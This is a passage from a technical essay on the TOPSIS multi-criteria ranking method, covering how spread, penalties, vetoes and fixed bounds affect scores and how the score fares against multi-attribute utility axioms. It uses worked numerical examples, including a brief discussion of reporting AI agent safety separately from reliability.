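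Two options show the effect of ε. The option (0.6, 0.4) has no spread, so it scores 0.6 for every ε. The option (1, 0.7) has a larger net benefit, 0.3 compared with 0.2, but is very uneven.

| ε | C of (0.6, 0.4) | C of (1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 1 (ordinary TOPSIS) | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.632 |
| No effect of spread (ε → ∞) | 0.600 | 0.650 |

Ordinary TOPSIS ranks the even option slightly higher, but a user who thinks the larger net benefit should win can get that result by raising ε. *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* includes a similar case in data on the technical condition of ten buses, with eight equally weighted criteria such as top speed and fuel consumption. One bus has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.09, and another has 0.94 and 0.08. Ordinary TOPSIS ranks the second bus higher, by 0.904 to 0.903, while ranking on the mean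 alone would reverse the order.

Changing ε changes how strongly spread counts, but for any ε, the more even of two options with the same mean scores higher above the midline and lower below it. Szczęch and Susmaga interpret this in terms of attitudes to risk. An uneven option has a lower minimum and a higher maximum than an even one with the same mean, so disliking spread is pessimistic and liking it is optimistic. The ordinary score combines the two attitudes, and they say that anyone who uses it must accept both. A user who wants to favour even options throughout has to rank by distance from the ideal point alone.

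They also propose rules that rank by the mean first and use spread only to break ties. The tie-break has little effect on finely measured data, because exact ties are rare. In the bus example, it decides between two buses with a mean of 0.88, but they tie only because of rounding. The means calculated from the separate criteria are about 0.881 and 0.884.

As ε grows without limit, the score depends only on the position along the line between the reference points. This limit is equivalent to TOPSIS with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on the criteria without squaring them, only when the weights are equal, though Szczęch and Susmaga describe the two as equivalent. With Manhattan distance, the distances to the best and worst points always add up to the same total, so the score is an ordinary weighted average with the stated weights. The elliptic limit still uses the squared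 weights. With weights of 2 and 1, Manhattan distance gives (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.50 and (0.6, 0.8) a score of 0.47, while the elliptic limit reverses the ranking, with scores of 0.50 and 0.52.

Ciardiello and Genovese used randomly generated ratings and weights to compare the TOPSIS rankings under each distance with those of a weighted sum, using nine measures of similarity. They found that Manhattan distance gave rankings extremely similar to the weighted sum's. An analyst who wants to remove the effect of spread and keep the stated weights can therefore use Manhattan distance or a weighted sum.

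Increasing the effect of spread causes a more serious problem. Szczęch and Susmaga require that only the ideal point gets the highest score and only the anti-ideal point the lowest. For scores based on a single distance, this requirement sets a lower limit on ε. With three equally weighted criteria, the limit is 0.6325 for distance from the anti-ideal point. At that value, an option with full marks on two criteria and zero on the third ties with the ideal. They allow any positive ε for the combined score because it always meets the requirement.

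The requirement is too weak to guarantee that an option ranks above one it dominates. With ε = 0.4, a value from the bus example, the option (1, 0.1) scores 0.877 and the option (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.900. The second has less benefit and the same penalty, yet it ranks higher. The failure is smaller but still occurs with ε = 0.8, where (1, 0.1) scores 0.922 and (0.98, 0.1) scores 0.923.

Such pairs exist for every ε below 1. Let x = 1 − b be the shortfall in benefit. The squared distance from the ideal point is then proportional to

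(x + p)² + (x − p)²/ε²

When x = 0, the slope of this expression in x is 2p(1 − 1/ε²), which is negative if ε is below 1 and there is any penalty. Giving up a little benefit then moves the option closer to the ideal, because it makes the profile more even. Near the ideal point, the proportional change in D⁻ is small, so the score rises. The slope is zero at ε = 1 and positive for larger ε. Ordinary TOPSIS therefore gives spread as much influence as it can have without breaking dominance, and a user can safely reduce that influence but not increase it.

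## What the score does with a penalty

With equal weights, TOPSIS treats avoiding a penalty exactly like gaining a benefit. This is harmless when the benefit is floor space and the penalty is rent, but harder to accept when the penalty is an injury or a polluted river, because people may want to compare that harm with doing nothing, or to refuse it whatever the benefits.

### Doing nothing ties with the worst penalty

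In the earlier example, N (0, 0) and M (1, 1) both score 0.5. If the options were drugs, M would cure every patient and give every patient the worst side effect on the scale. TOPSIS would rank it equal to giving no drug.

Opricovic and Tzeng give a similar example, in which a beginner must choose a mountain to climb. The three destinations have risk ratings of 1, 2 and 5 and altitudes of 3,000, 3,750 and 4,500 metres. Altitude counts as a benefit, and the two criteria have equal weights.

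| Normalisation and units | Safest and lowest | Middle | Riskiest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Vector, risk rated 1 to 5, metres above sea level | 0.762 | 0.722 | 0.238 |
| Vector, risk rated 6 to 10, kilometres above the foothills | 0.489 | 0.612 | 0.511 |

With linear normalisation, the most dangerous climb ties with the safest one. Vector normalisation breaks the tie, but which climb ranks higher depends on where the risk scale starts. For the beginner, TOPSIS scores the safest climb much higher if the scale starts at 1, and the most dangerous one slightly higher if it starts at 6.

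VIKOR also ranks the two extreme climbs equal, and N and M have the same net benefit, 0. The tie comes from the bounds. Rescaling both criteria to run from 0 to 1 makes the largest benefit and the worst penalty the same size, which is correct only if that benefit would exactly offset that penalty.

Suppose a council scales benefits from £0 to £1 million and costs from £0 to £200,000. A project that brings £1 million of benefits for £200,000 then becomes (1, 1) and ties with doing nothing, although it leaves the council £800,000 better off. If both scales run from £0 to £1 million, the same project becomes (1, 0.2) and scores 0.865.

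An analyst might try to correct the bounds with weights instead. With a weight of w₁ on the benefit and w₂ on the penalty, doing nothing is w₁ from the ideal point and w₂ from the anti-ideal point, so its score is

C(0, 0) = w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)

and M scores w₁ / (w₁ + w₂). The weights alone therefore fix the score of doing nothing.

Changing the weights changes the score of doing nothing, but it hardly changes which small projects beat that score. Starting from doing nothing, at (0, 0), a small benefit b shortens D⁺ from w₁ to about w₁(1 − b) and barely affects D⁻. A small penalty p shortens D⁻ from w₂ to about w₂(1 − p) and barely affects D⁺. The score depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so comparing a project with doing nothing depends only on the proportion by which each distance shrinks, and the weights cancel. A small enough project beats doing nothing if b is larger than p,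 whatever the weights.

| Weights (benefit, penalty) | Doing nothing | (0.05, 0.06) | (0.05, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.337 |
| 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| 1, 2 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.668 |

With weights of 2 and 1, a weighted sum gives the option (0.05, 0.06) a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so it ranks above doing nothing. On the council's first set of bounds, this option is a project that costs £12,000 and brings £50,000 of benefits. TOPSIS ranks it below doing nothing, even with the weight on benefits doubled, so the council has to change the bounds.

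None of this matters when somebody must choose one of the options and cannot choose to do nothing. A hospital that must replace a broken scanner needs to know which scanner is best, and it can ignore the score of having none. The OECD makes the same point about cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks policies by the ratio of effect to cost. Such a ranking can guide the choice if one policy has to go ahead, but it cannot show that any of them is worth undertaking. To show that, the effects and costs must be in the same units.

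The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) warns that multi-criteria methods in general have this limit. It says they cannot show that an action adds more to welfare than it takes away, so doing nothing could in principle be better than the top-ranked option. British public spending policy reflects the same concern. According to the Government Analysis Function, officials may use multi-criteria analysis only to appraise a long list, and must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

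TOPSIS can do somewhat better than the manual suggests if the analyst sets the bounds so that the worst penalty exactly cancels the largest benefit. With equal weights, a score above 1/2 then means an option is better than doing nothing. The analyst has to make the judgement that cost-benefit analysis requires, but only once, for the two ends of the scales.

### A maximal penalty can win below the midline

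When every option has a larger penalty than benefit, TOPSIS can choose the one with the worst possible penalty even if another has a better net benefit:

| Option (b, p) | Net benefit | D⁺ | D⁻ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1) | −0.20 | 1.020 | 0.800 | 0.440 |
| (0.4, 0.58) | −0.18 | 0.835 | 0.580 | 0.410 |

The winner is 22% farther from the ideal point than the loser, but it ranks higher because it is farther from the anti-ideal point by a larger percentage, 38%. This is the effect of spread described earlier, which raises the score of an uneven option below the midline.

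Opricovic and Tzeng show that an option farther from the ideal point than another still wins whenever its distance from the anti-ideal point is larger by a greater proportion. In the second row of their climbing table, the safest climb beats the middle one even though it is farther from the ideal point (0.114 against 0.108). They object that people normally choose by closeness to the ideal, and that staying far from the worst point is a goal only in particular situations.

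Near a net benefit of −0.47, where spread has its largest effect, an option with benefit 0.53 and penalty 1 scores 0.324, while one with benefit 0.32 and penalty 0.68 scores 0.320. Choosing the second option instead would reduce the penalty by 0.32 and the benefit by 0.21.

When the penalty is at its maximum, the formula also rewards a small increase in benefit more than an equal reduction in penalty. At (b, 1), the increase in benefit raises the score (2 − b)/b times as much, which is 19 times when b = 0.1. The ratio is smaller for larger changes. The option (0.1, 1) scores 0.069. Cutting its penalty by 0.05 raises the score to 0.079, while adding 0.05 of benefit raises it to 0.103.

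At the opposite extreme, the option (0, 0.2), which has no benefit and a small penalty, also scores 0.440 and also beats (0.4, 0.58).

The best reply is that nobody should choose any of these options if they can do nothing instead. With equal weights, doing nothing scores 0.5 and every option below the midline scores less, so none of them can rank first if doing nothing is on the list. This reply fails when doing nothing is impossible. A river authority that must flood one of two valleys may have no option above the midline, and its choice then depends entirely on the ranking below it. The reply also fails when somebody uses the full ranking, for example to decide which harmful factories to inspect first.

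In those cases the analyst can reduce the influence of spread with the parameter ε from *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS*. Setting ε to 3 lowers the score of (0.8, 1) to 0.407 and leaves (0.4, 0.58) at 0.410, so the ranking again matches net benefit. Ranking only by distance from the ideal point also puts (0.4, 0.58) first.

### Penalties beyond the worst bound

With fixed bounds, unlike observed ones, an option can be worse than the worst value the analyst allowed for. Suppose the bound on the penalty is 1 and an option has no benefit and a penalty of 3. It is 2 from the anti-ideal point and √10 = 3.162 from the ideal point, so it scores 2/5.162 = 0.387. A better option, with no benefit and a penalty of 1, scores 0.

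| Penalty of an option with no benefit | Score without clipping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.472 |
| 100 | 0.497 |

Beyond the bound, a larger penalty moves the option farther from both reference points. The two distances become nearly equal, and the score approaches 1/2. The useless option with a penalty of 3 therefore scores higher than (0.3, 0.8), which scores 0.253, and with a penalty of 10 it also scores higher than (0.8, 1).

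If the option has some benefit, the score keeps falling for a while after the penalty passes the bound. It reaches its lowest value when

p = b + √[b² + (1 − b)²]

and rises from there. The turning point is 1 for an option with no benefit, 1.21 for a benefit of 0.5 and 2 for the full benefit. An option with the full benefit scores 0.414 at a penalty of 2 and 0.427 at a penalty of 3, so no penalty, however large, can bring its score below 0.414. An analyst who tests the software with penalties just over the bound could miss the error.

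The difference between the squared distances is still 2(b − p), so with equal weights an option whose penalty exceeds its benefit still scores below 1/2. The score can therefore still be used to identify options that are worse than doing nothing, but no longer to rank them.

The usual repair is clipping, which replaces any penalty above 1 with 1. The option with no benefit and a penalty of 3 then scores 0, as it should, and a larger penalty can never raise a score. But all penalties above 1 now count the same as a penalty of 1. The option (0.5, 1) dominates (0.5, 100) but only ties with it, and (0.51, 100) beats both. Clipping also makes the tie with doing nothing much worse, because every option with the full benefit and a penalty of 1 or more now scores 0.5, the same as doing nothing.

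Raising the bound until it covers every conceivable harm avoids this, but then ordinary penalties have almost no effect on the score. With a bound of 10, the penalties of A (0.8, 0.5) and B (0.5, 0.2) shrink to 0.05 and 0.02. The two options no longer tie: A scores 0.858 and B scores 0.687, because A has the larger benefit.

Another option is a curved scale, p = x/(x + k), where x is the raw harm and k is a typical harm. Harms of k, 3k and 9k become 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Every increase in harm raises p and lowers the score. Because p never reaches 1, no option needs clipping, but an option with the full benefit scores above doing nothing no matter how much harm it causes.

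Costa and colleagues explain that when a new option falls outside the bounds, an analyst can either discard it or move the bounds to include it, which can change the order of the options already ranked. The Government Analysis Function allows analysts to screen out options beyond a preset range, but warns them not to make the range narrower than necessary. Screening suits a harm that nobody would accept. If the bound was only a guess at the largest likely value, screening may exclude a good option because the guess was wrong.

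### Benefit can always buy some penalty

Even with sound bounds, TOPSIS does not rule out any harm. Any option that scores less than 0.5 can lose to one with the maximum penalty and a large enough benefit, because the score at (b, 1) rises from 0 to 0.5 as b rises from 0 to 1.

Unequal weights can raise this limit. If the benefit has twice the weight of the penalty, M scores 0.667 and (0.6, 0.1) scores 0.650. An option with the worst penalty on the scale then ranks above one with a small penalty and a substantial benefit. A weighted sum with the same weights would rank (0.6, 0.1) higher, by 1.1 to 1.0.

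This is compensation, the literature's term for letting a good result on one criterion make up for a bad one on another. People often want this. A tenant who would accept no rent increase for any amount of extra space could never move to a larger, more expensive flat. Compensation is a fault only when the person considers some level of a penalty unacceptable. For those cases, the Government Analysis Function suggests setting an absolute minimum on a criterion and eliminating the options that fail it before the analysis begins. Some other methods treat the penalty as a constraint throughout.

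### Vetoes

Costa and colleagues build such a limit into TOPSIS itself. In their method, TOPSIS-RAD, the user sets a vetoed level and a desired level for each criterion. The method removes every option that falls short of a vetoed level on any criterion and caps the remaining options' figures at the desired levels. It then rescales each criterion so that the vetoed level becomes 0 and the desired level becomes 1, and calculates the usual score.

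This does rule out a harm, and no benefit can buy it back. But the vetoed level also becomes the worst point, so it affects the options that pass. In the running example, suppose the user vetoes penalties worse than 0.6 and leaves the other bounds at 0 and 1:

| Option (b, p) | Worst penalty at 1, no veto | Veto at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| N (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A (0.8, 0.5) | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| B (0.5, 0.2) | 0.637 | 0.581 |
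| M (1, 1) | 0.500 | removed |

The veto removes M, as intended. It also breaks the tie between A and B and puts A below doing nothing, because a penalty of 0.5 is now 83% of the worst allowed and A's benefit is only 80% of the best. The user wanted to exclude penalties above 0.6 and may not have wanted to count a penalty of 0.5 more heavily.

The same thing happens in the paper's examples, which use ten options and four benefit criteria. Ordinary TOPSIS with observed bounds ranks option A5 first, with a score of 0.712, and A7 third, with 0.618. A vetoed level of 20 on every criterion removes one option, A8, and puts A7 first with 0.731 and A5 third with 0.688. The winner changes because the new worst point lies far below the observed minimum on some criteria, such as the first, where the minimum is 58. Removing A8 does not explain the change, since deleting it and recalculating with observed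 bounds leaves A5 first, by 0.634 to 0.490.

In another pair of runs, the desired level is 80 on every criterion and only the vetoed levels differ. A5 passes the veto both times, but it ranks second with one set of vetoed levels and last of the nine remaining options with the other. Costa and colleagues call this intended behaviour, because the vetoed and desired levels should determine which profiles rank highly. They also advise users to repeat the evaluation with different vetoed levels. A user who wants only a veto can more simply remove the unacceptable options first, then score the rest on bounds chosen separately.

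The printed formulas reverse a penalty twice, as does the algorithm of Shih and colleagues, so anyone who applies the method to a penalty should first replace it with the penalty avoided. The examples contain only benefits, so the mistake does not show up in them.

A veto can also treat options with nearly equal penalties very differently. With the limit at 0.6, it keeps an option with a penalty of 0.59 in the ranking and removes one with 0.61, whatever their benefits. This is reasonable where a law or safety standard sets the limit, but harder to defend if the penalty is an estimate with an error of several hundredths.

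### A limit on what good results can buy

*Strong Sustainability Paradigm in TOPSIS Method* (Karczmarczyk, Drożdż and colleagues, 2025) proposes a softer approach called STOPSIS, short for Sustainable TOPSIS. The method starts from a debate in environmental economics. Weak sustainability assumes that other forms of capital can replace natural capital, so that a road or a factory can make up for a lost wetland. Strong sustainability denies this, and the paper treats the compensation in ordinary TOPSIS as a form of the weak view.

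Their method adjusts the data before TOPSIS begins. For each criterion, it calculates the mean of the options and pulls the better-than-average figures towards it. A benefit x above the mean becomes

x − s(x − mean)

where s is a coefficient between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, an option keeps half of its lead over the average, and with s = 1 it keeps none. Figures worse than the average stay as they are.

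Karczmarczyk and colleagues tested the method on seven offshore wind farms planned for the Słupsk Bank in the Baltic Sea, using 30 equally weighted criteria such as power, jobs, carbon savings, water depth and investment costs. The largest project, Baltica 2, has a power figure of 1,498, compared with 350 and 400 for the two smallest. But it does worse on several other criteria, including costs and support for local communities.

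| Project | s = 0 (ordinary TOPSIS) | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltica 2 | 0.611 (1st) | 0.621 (2nd) | 0.635 (5th) |
| Baltic Power | 0.599 (2nd) | 0.658 (1st) | 0.749 (1st) |
| Bałtyk III | 0.494 (4th) | 0.557 (4th) | 0.690 (2nd) |

Baltic Power overtakes Baltica 2 at some s between 0.1 and 0.2, so even a slight limit on compensation changes the winner. Baltica 2's score rises slightly as s increases, because the ideal point moves down with the trimmed figures, but its rivals' scores rise faster.

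The case shows that the coefficient affects the ranking, but not that the new ranking is more sustainable, because there is no independent measure of sustainability to compare it with. The method reduces an option's lead on criteria such as power, concession fees and investment costs in the same way as a lead on carbon savings, unless the user sets s separately for each criterion.

STOPSIS also sets no minimum for any criterion. It leaves a project's terrible environmental result unchanged, and average results on the other criteria can still make up for it. In the running example, the mean benefit and the mean penalty avoided are both 0.575. With s = 1, the scores of A and B rise to 0.910, but N and M still tie at 0.5. The method therefore reduces the reward for excellence without excluding any project for the harm it does. Because the mean depends on the list of options, adding a poor project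 also lowers the level above which the others lose their advantage.

The printed rule for penalty criteria has the wrong sign. It pulls high penalties down towards the mean, which would make the worst harms look milder. With s = 1, M's penalty would fall from 1 to 0.425, and M would have the same figures as A. The wind-farm calculation apparently avoided this mistake, because the paper describes the favourable cable-length figures moving towards the mean. Users can correct the problem by applying the benefit rule to the amount of penalty avoided.

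### Keeping safety out of the average

A more radical answer is to leave the penalty out of the score and report it separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. They measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety for 15 models. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three, and they report safety separately.

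They left safety out because violations are rare and can be severe. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and an average would hide this. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

where a violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of its tasks therefore gets 0.99 for safety.

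Suppose this agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three measures. If safety were part of the average, the violations would lower the result only from 0.85 to 0.8475, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would make up for them. With equal weights and fixed bounds, the TOPSIS score would fall even less, from 0.8314 to 0.8309. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that no gain in consistency can offset a loss of safety.

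The argument applies to any penalty that measures a rare disaster by its average, including the paper's safety score, which multiplies probability by severity. An agent with mild violations in 4% of its tasks also gets 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. A minimum on the safety score would treat the two agents alike, so a constraint meant to prevent catastrophes has to limit the rate of severe violations directly. Such a limit is possible because the paper reports violations by severity.

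Checking the limit takes a lot of data. The safety analysis by severity uses a simulated customer-service test with 26 tasks, and the standard protocol runs each task five times, for a total of 130 runs. A violation that occurs once in a thousand runs has an 88% chance of not appearing in those 130, so an agent could easily pass and be dangerous.

Reporting safety separately also leaves some choices unresolved. If two agents both meet the safety limit, but one is slightly safer and the other is much more consistent, the overall score leaves out the difference in safety. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their overall score does not fully measure reliability, and they plan to look for a principled way to include safety again.

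## Testing the score against the axioms of multi-attribute utility

With fixed bounds and weights, C is a value function for anyone who always prefers the option with the higher score. Testing C against the axioms of multi-attribute utility shows what other preferences that person must have. The table gives the results for bounds of 0 and 1. It omits independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds because an option's score doesn't depend on the other options when the bounds are fixed.

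| Condition | Does C satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes, for options within the bounds |
| Preferential independence, with three or more criteria | No |
| Some additive value function gives the same order | No, even with two criteria |
| The average score ranks gambles correctly | Only if the person's choices between gambles happen to fit |

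### Order, continuity and monotonicity

The ranking by C is complete and transitive because each option gets a single number, and numbers can always be ordered. *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* calls the result a total pre-order, a ranking that compares every pair and allows ties. The two distances add up to at least the distance between the reference points, so the formula divides by zero only if every weight is zero. Susmaga and colleagues exclude that case by requiring at least one positive weight.

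An analyst can still lose transitivity by treating close scores as ties. Suppose three options score 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and the analyst ignores differences of up to 0.05. The first option then ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first.

Continuity means that a tiny change in an option cannot make its position jump. More exactly, if a series of options that all rank at least as high as X approaches an option Y, then Y also ranks at least as high as X. The score C satisfies this because both distances change smoothly. With two equally weighted criteria, moving one by 0.01 changes the score by at most 0.0071.

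Some rules related to TOPSIS fail this test. One of the tie-breaking rules in *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* ranks options by their mean and, above the midline, puts the more even option first if the means are equal. Take the benefit-penalty pairs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.5), which both have a net benefit of 0.2. The first ranks higher because it is more even, but raising the second option's benefit to 0.7001 puts that option ahead. With C, the second option's benefit has to reach about 0.709 before it overtakes the first. An argument that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu shows that no value function can represent the tie-breaking rule over the whole square. Every possible mean would need its own separate interval of the number line, and there are too many means for that.

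The earlier proof of monotonicity for a benefit and a penalty also works, inside the bounds, for any number of criteria with positive weights. The person's preferences must be monotonic too, meaning that a higher figure on each criterion is either always better or always worse. *Optimizing photovoltaic thermal (PVT) collector selection*, which applies TOPSIS to solar collectors that produce both electricity and heat, lists this among the method's assumptions.

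Ciardiello and Genovese add a condition they call trade-off sensitivity, which requires a small change in one weight to change an option's score. They prove that TOPSIS with straight-line distance satisfies it except in special cases. If each distance instead counts only the largest difference on any criterion, a small change in some weights usually has no effect on the score.

With fixed bounds, the special cases have a simple description. Let u be an option's rescaled value on a criterion, with 1 as the best. Giving that criterion slightly more weight raises the option's score if u is larger than C, lowers it if u is smaller, and has no immediate effect if the two are equal. Option A (0.8, 0.5) has a score of 0.637. Increasing the weight of the benefit by a tenth raises this to 0.649, because 0.8 is above 0.637. Increasing the weight of the penalty by a tenth lowers it to 0.624, because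 the penalty avoided is only 0.5. A weighted average follows the same rule, so in this respect TOPSIS behaves as a user would expect. (The derivative that Ciardiello and Genovese print has the wrong sign, but their proof needs only the fact that it is not zero.)

### A criterion on which two options are equal can decide between them

Preferential independence fails as soon as there are three criteria. Suppose an employer rates applicants from 0 to 1 on a written test, an interview and experience, with equal weights. A specialist scores 1 on the test and 0 in the interview, and an all-rounder scores 0.5 on both. They have the same experience rating, c, so their ratings are (1, 0, c) and (0.5, 0.5, c).

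| Experience of both applicants | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.414 | 0.366 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| c = 1 | 0.586 | 0.634 |

If neither applicant has any experience, TOPSIS ranks the specialist first. If both have the maximum, it ranks the all-rounder first. The ranking therefore depends on the applicants' level of experience, even though it is the same for both.

The squared distances show why. On the test and interview alone, the specialist's squared distance from each reference point is 1 and the all-rounder's is 0.5. Experience adds c² to both applicants' squared distances from the worst point and (1 − c)² to their squared distances from the best point. The specialist is therefore always farther from both points, which is an advantage when measured from the worst point and a disadvantage when measured from the best. When c is low, the distances from the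 worst point are short, so the specialist's advantage there is proportionally large. When c is high, the distances from the best point are short, so the all-rounder's advantage there counts for more.

Ranking by either distance alone would satisfy the axiom, because the shared criterion adds the same amount to both applicants' squared distances and cannot change which is larger. The score fails because it divides one distance by the sum of the two. A shared criterion can therefore reverse the order only if the two distances rank the applicants differently on the other criteria. An applicant who is both nearer to the ideal and farther from the anti-ideal on the test and interview stays ahead at every shared level of experience.

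The reversal also occurs when the applicants' totals differ. An all-rounder who scores 0.55 on both the test and the interview has a higher total than the specialist. The all-rounder still loses by 0.396 to 0.414 when neither applicant has experience, but wins by 0.666 to 0.586 when both have full experience.

Changing the weights does not remove the problem either. For any positive weights, some options tie with (0.5, 0.5) at a score of 1/2 on the first two criteria alone, and the third criterion can break the tie either way. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, one such option is (0.6, 0.1), which scores higher than (0.5, 0.5) if c = 0 (0.435 to 0.427) and lower if c = 1 (0.565 to 0.573).

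Analysts often leave out a criterion on which all the options are equal, reasoning that it cannot help to choose between them. This is safe with a weighted sum. It is also safe in TOPSIS with observed bounds, because the criterion drops out of the distances. Fixing the bounds removes the influence of the other options, but the criterion then stays in both distances, so leaving it out can change the ranking.

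Preferential independence is easy to confuse with statistical independence, which means that one criterion's values give no information about another's. Ciardiello and Genovese report that TOPSIS requires independent criteria, that real data seldom meet this requirement, and that the rankings may then be biased. *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* mentions a published remedy that replaces straight-line distance with Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlation. This does not restore preferential independence, because when the criteria are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance is just straight-line distance on rescaled criteria, and the same reversals occur.

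### No additive value function gives the same order

Because preferential independence fails, no additive value function can reproduce the ranking when there are three or more criteria. Such a function would score each applicant by adding terms for the test, the interview and experience. The two applicants' experience terms would be equal and cancel, so their order could not depend on c.

Debreu proved the converse in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960). If preferences over three or more criteria are continuous and preferential independence holds throughout, an additive value function exists. Krantz, Luce and colleagues gave algebraic versions of the conditions in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), including the stronger condition required for two criteria. Keeney and Raiffa brought the conditions to decision analysts in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which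 Ciardiello and Genovese cite for the additive form.

With two criteria, preferential independence follows from monotonicity, so C satisfies it. Additivity requires more, and one way to test for it is to compare exchange rates. For an option (b, q), where q is the penalty avoided, the exchange rate is the amount of q that makes up for a small change in b, per unit of that change. If a value function has the form f(b) + g(q), this rate equals f′(b)/g′(q).

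Two levels of b and two levels of q give four options, which form the corners of a rectangle. Multiplying the exchange rates at either pair of opposite corners gives f′(b₁)f′(b₂) / [g′(q₁)g′(q₂)], so the two products must be equal. Replacing the function with another that gives the same order, such as its square or logarithm, multiplies both slopes at each option by the same factor and leaves the exchange rates unchanged, so the rule tests the ranking rather than the formula used to produce it.

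For TOPSIS with equal weights, the exchange rate is

[b(D⁺)² + (1 − b)(D⁻)²] / [q(D⁺)² + (1 − q)(D⁻)²]

At b = 0.25 and q = 0.5, the squared distances are (D⁻)² = 0.3125 and (D⁺)² = 0.8125, and the rate is 0.4375/0.5625 = 0.778. The same calculation gives the other three:

| | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.25 | 0.778 | 1.667 |
| b = 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The product of the exchange rates is 0.778 × 3 = 2.333 on one diagonal and 1.667 × 1 = 1.667 on the other. The two products would be equal if the function were additive. Raising b from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the exchange rate by 1.29 when q is 0.5, but by 1.8 when q is 1.

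This argument assumes that f and g have slopes. The Reidemeister condition, illustrated earlier with flats and rents, does not need that assumption, because it compares whole steps. In terms of benefit and penalty:

- (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2) both score 0.500, so raising the benefit from 0 to 0.2 exactly makes up for a rise in penalty from 0 to 0.2;
- (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.346) both score 0.440, so the same gain in benefit also makes up for a rise in penalty from 0.2 to 0.346;
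- (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2) both score 0.691, so raising the benefit from 0.5 to 0.6 makes up for the rise in penalty from 0 to 0.2.

The two rises in penalty are worth the same gain in benefit, so an additive function would treat them as equal steps. Raising the benefit from 0.5 to 0.6 would then also offset the rise in penalty from 0.2 to 0.346. It does not under TOPSIS, because (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.637 and (0.6, 0.346) scores only 0.627.

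The gap is small, which fits the earlier result that equal-weight TOPSIS can disagree with net benefit only when two options are close. An additive function can approximate the TOPSIS ranking well but cannot reproduce it exactly.

Ciardiello and Genovese also conclude that TOPSIS with straight-line distance is not additive, but they test a different property. They add a second table of ratings to the first and check whether each option's score rises by a multiple of its added ratings. Their test depends on the scores themselves, and two formulas can give different scores but the same ranking. They credit Manhattan distance with only a weaker form of additivity, because new ratings can move the observed ideal and anti-ideal points. With fixed bounds, those points do not move, and the Manhattan score is an ordinary weighted average, which is fully additive.

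Their simulations give some idea of how the difference grows with the number of criteria. They ranked between 25 and 100 random options on three, six or nine criteria, with 50 random cases for each combination. Agreement between ordinary TOPSIS and a weighted sum, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, fell with more criteria and rose with more options. Non-additivity is only part of the explanation, because TOPSIS also squares the weights. The experiment used random weights and cannot separate the two effects.

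### The score does not say how to choose between gambles

A person might agree with every ranking that C produces and still disagree with it about risk. Consider a second score built from the squared distances:

S = (D⁻)² / [(D⁻)² + (D⁺)²]

S equals C² / [C² + (1 − C)²], which rises with C. The two scores therefore rank all options with certain outcomes in the same order, and both give 1 to the ideal point and 0 to the anti-ideal point.

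Suppose a decision maker can choose between the option (0.6, 0.4) for certain and a gamble with a 65% chance of the ideal point and a 35% chance of the anti-ideal point. The gamble averages 0.65 on both scales, while the sure option has a C of 0.60 and an S of 0.36/0.52 = 0.692. Maximising the average of C therefore means taking the gamble, but maximising the average of S means taking the sure option. Nothing in the TOPSIS procedure favours C over S for this purpose, because the analyst never asks about gambles.

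For C to be an expected-utility function, the person must also be indifferent between any sure option and a gamble that gives the ideal point with a probability equal to the option's score, and the anti-ideal point otherwise. An analyst can check this by asking what chance of the ideal point the person would need before giving up (0.6, 0.4). If the answer is 60%, C fits at that point, and if it is 69%, S fits better. Answers for several options would show whether C, S or some other rescaling is right. If two options with equal scores get clearly different answers, no rescaling will work, because the person's preferences do not match the ranking.

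The assumption also has consequences for gambles in which benefit and penalty vary together. Both gambles in the table are coin tosses in which the benefit is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5 and the penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. They differ only in which benefit comes with which penalty.

| Coin toss between (b, p) | Average C | Average S |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
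| (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5) | 0.691 | 0.833 |

Keeney and Raiffa call preferences additively independent if a person is always indifferent between gambles that give each criterion the same odds but combine the results differently. Above the midline, C gives a higher average to a chance of getting both good results together, while S gives a higher average to getting one good result for certain. Below the midline, these rankings reverse. For example, a toss between (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) averages 0.25 in both C and S, while a toss between (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) averages 0.309 in C and 0.167 in S.

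This matters when an analyst scores a project under several scenarios and averages the scores, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The average is meaningful only if the expected value of C correctly represents preferences over gambles. Ranking projects within each scenario does not require this assumption.

### Do real preferences interact in this way?

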